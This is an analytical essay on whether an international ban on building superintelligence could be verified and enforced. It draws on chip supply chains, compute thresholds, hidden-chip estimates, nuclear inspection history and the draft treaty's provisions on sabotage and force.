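Earlier bans could survive cheating because no single breach was decisive. The Biological Weapons Convention outlived a Soviet breach that lasted about twenty years, and the norm against gene-edited babies outlived He Jiankui's experiment. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence do not think it could recover from a breakout, in which somebody builds superintelligence before anyone can stop them. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The protocol on blinding lasers, they point out, does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, but their own treaty has to prevent accidents too.

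People who think a superintelligence could be controlled also have reason to fear a breach, because the cheater would own something no other country could match. The demand for near-perfect compliance therefore doesn't depend entirely on the belief that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that somebody secretly builds a superintelligence despite the ban. If *p* stays constant and the years are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

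| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% |

To keep the total below 1 per cent over thirty years, the yearly chance would have to stay below about 1 in 3,000.

Withstanding cheating is less demanding than it sounds, because most cheating would fail. Somebody would have to try, hide the project for long enough, and then succeed at something nobody has done before. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody tried, a 20 per cent chance that they stayed hidden and a 10 per cent chance that the project worked, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence for any of the three. The risk would rise as chips spread and methods improved, and fall if inspectors got better.

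A ban could also be worth having even if it might fail. Someone who thinks that open competition would almost certainly produce a superintelligence within thirty years should regard a 26 per cent chance under a ban as a great improvement. Critics can reply that whoever built one despite a ban would probably be the least scrupulous developer, working in secret, so a breach might be worse than open development.

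Inspectors would also have to catch violations much sooner than in the earlier cases. The Soviet germ programme was discovered only after it had made weapons, and He Jiankui's experiment only after the babies were born, but the discoveries still did some good. Under a ban on superintelligence, someone would have to discover a project in time to stop it before it is finished.

### What inspectors could see

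AI is easier to check than biology in one respect, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, while a germ weapon can be made in an ordinary building with the same fermenter as a vaccine. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment and transmission lines are visible in satellite images.

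The chips also depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

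Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on these bottlenecks. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. To find undeclared clusters, governments would compare declarations with manufacturers' sales records, study electricity use and satellite images, interview technicians and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

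At the declared sites, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the machines, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors could rerun some of the work a company had declared to check that it had told the truth. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

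The draft bases its timetable on how quickly a cluster could reach the ban's limit of 10²⁴ training operations. The estimates below assume chips running at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
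| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would find a cluster of any size up to 1,000 chips just before it could finish a forbidden run. But finding one a month late would not necessarily be a disaster, because the limit on runs is deliberately cautious, and companies have already exceeded it without creating a superintelligence.

### The chips nobody can place

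Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing cheating at monitored sites, keeping new chips out of unmonitored ones, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect present methods to be enough for the first two, because inspectors can cut the power to a site and governments can halt chip production. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first job to fail. The proposals cover this job less than they cover monitoring known sites.

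Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers should do much better. But satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s.

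Even a very good search might miss enough chips to be dangerous. If governments accounted for 99.9 per cent of the chips, about 20,000 would still be missing. If those were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, about thirty times Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4. A single building holding them all would probably be visible from space. Twenty buildings with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to spot, but training one model across them would be slower because data takes longer to travel between sites. The draft therefore prohibits research into methods that make training across many sites easier.

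According to Scher and colleagues, smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They argue that delay makes the problem worse, because more chips will be spread among more owners and governments may start building secret data centres once they understand what is at stake.

Better algorithms would be the bigger threat. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 12 in four years, too few to require registration under the draft.

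### Research on eight chips

Of the draft's provisions, the restriction on research poses verification problems most like those in biology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. The draft would require registration only at twice that size, so a researcher could break the ban using hardware that anyone may keep at home.

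Governments would still have ways to catch researchers who broke the ban. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wanted to use them would eventually need a bigger cluster. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the field, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Scher lists 28 possible measures. Governments could station auditors inside former AI companies, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978, or use AI to search the companies' code for signs of forbidden work. They could also pay informants. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher admits that some of these measures are not ready to use and that others, such as lie detectors, may be unreliable.

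He guesses informally that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in the same proportion, then at 10 per cent, algorithms would improve as much in a thirty-year halt as they now do in three years, which would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 27. At 1 per cent, the factor would be only about 1.4. The ban would be fairly stable at 1 per cent, but at 10 per cent the regulators would have to lower their limits repeatedly and search for ever smaller clusters.

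The guess also assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, and perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. Copying a program is much easier than recruiting a scientist, and small models can run on home computers. Skilled biologists stayed away from human cloning partly because it could end their careers, a deterrent that wouldn't apply to AI systems. But governments could monitor AI systems closely without raising the legal and moral objections that similar surveillance of people would.

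### How long nuclear inspection took

Nuclear inspection is the most encouraging precedent for checking a ban, but it took decades to develop. Mauricio Baker reviewed its history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first inspected only research reactors, because states would not accept more. During the 1960s it extended its inspections to every facility a state declared. These inspections worked for declared facilities. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the agency's full safeguards.

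However, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities, and inspectors missed them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Baker finds that the negotiators left this gap in the inspections because they assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites, and that most states lacked the skill to build them. They also thought governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked.

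The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 persuaded many states to accept stricter inspections. Many have since signed Additional Protocols, which allow the International Atomic Energy Agency to request access to almost any location and test it for traces of nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted inspections gradually. Their first agreements to limit strategic arms, in 1972, relied on satellites because Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. They accepted inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987 and of long-range missiles a few years later.

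Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification, but few states have tested these versions. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while under an Additional Protocol. The International Atomic Energy Agency did detect undeclared activity there, though it could not establish the details. The agency can also be slow. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with these protocols had undeclared nuclear activities.

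Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking rules on large-scale AI training would be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have already handled. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' secrets. American and Russian inspectors did something similar under the New START treaty, when they counted each other's warheads beneath soft covers that hid the designs. Governments would also need to set up a modest inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly when they wanted to. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less.

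Nuclear inspectors were able to learn from failure, which weakens the comparison with an AI ban. They missed Iraq's nuclear programme, and governments gave them more powers before anyone had died from an Iraqi nuclear bomb. If a single breach would be fatal, the inspectors of an AI ban cannot learn that way. Scher and colleagues suggest starting small. The United States and China would first track chips within their own borders, then warn each other of large training runs, then test inspection methods together, and only afterwards sign the full treaty. They could then make mistakes while the stakes were lower, provided they began well before the danger became acute.

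### Whether today's tools are enough

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out now, but they warn that advances in AI could undermine it. Their institute campaigns for the treaty, so they have reason to stress feasibility. Other researchers are more cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some of the methods need years of work, and that governments may not have that long if they wait for a catastrophe before starting. The draft's commentary, for instance, gives an estimate of two to five years for developing chips with reliable built-in monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that researchers have proposed many methods but are unclear about how to combine them so that each covers the weak points of the others. Even checking a company's declared work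 by rerunning it is harder than it sounds, because chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice.

Fujimoto and Benz go further and say that arms control is not prepared for AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. For example, they used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. They are right, but they are writing about military AI, where inspectors would need to know what a system will do. To enforce a compute limit, inspectors would need to know only how many chips there are and what kind of work they are doing, and they could check much of that physically. The objection would be much stronger if inspectors also had to judge what people were using existing models for.

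The draft also has a political weakness that better technology would not fix. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and at the start its only members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the permanent members of the Security Council can block a complaint under the BWC. The draft tries to compensate by having both countries' intelligence services keep monitoring for violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a surprise inspection, but Scher notes that nobody has ever used the procedure.

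### Force

None of the four standard precedents authorises its parties to attack a violator. A party to the BWC can at most complain to the Security Council. The draft agreement on superintelligence, by contrast, lets a party act on its own, even against a state that never joined, if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first. If they fail, the party may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat has gone, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

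Scher and colleagues say they wrote this down because deterrence is central to the plan and explicit rules make abuse less likely. They point out that governments already use force in this way without a treaty. Israel and the United States reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Some strategists would rely on the threat of such attacks alone. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states would sabotage any country that tried to dominate AI, much as nuclear powers deter one another with the threat of retaliation.

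The evidence for sabotage is mixed. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it, and Baker records that Iran later enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade. Delaying an AI project would also be valuable, but only before training finished. Sabotaging a bomb factory can still limit production after the first bomb is built, whereas the owner of a finished model can copy it to another country in hours.

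A government could also attack on bad evidence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Under the draft, the executive council would review each use of force, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A country outside the treaty would not have promised not to retaliate. The UN Charter, which takes precedence over other treaties, recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers would deny that training a model counts as one. The threat of force is also much less credible against a nuclear power, because bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters compare with superintelligence.

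The draft relies on withholding AI chips, rather than on bombing, to restrain most countries outside the ban. Members could buy the chips and use them under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. Since chips last only a few years, a country that stayed out would gradually lose the ones it had. This would work well against a state with no chip industry, but China is building one, so the plan depends on China being a member.

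Leaving the agreement would be harder than never joining. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or disable them under supervision, and it could still face attack afterwards. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the barriers to leaving are difficult to enforce. They suggest, among other things, that American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Nuclear treaties have let inspectors count a rival's missiles but not disable them.
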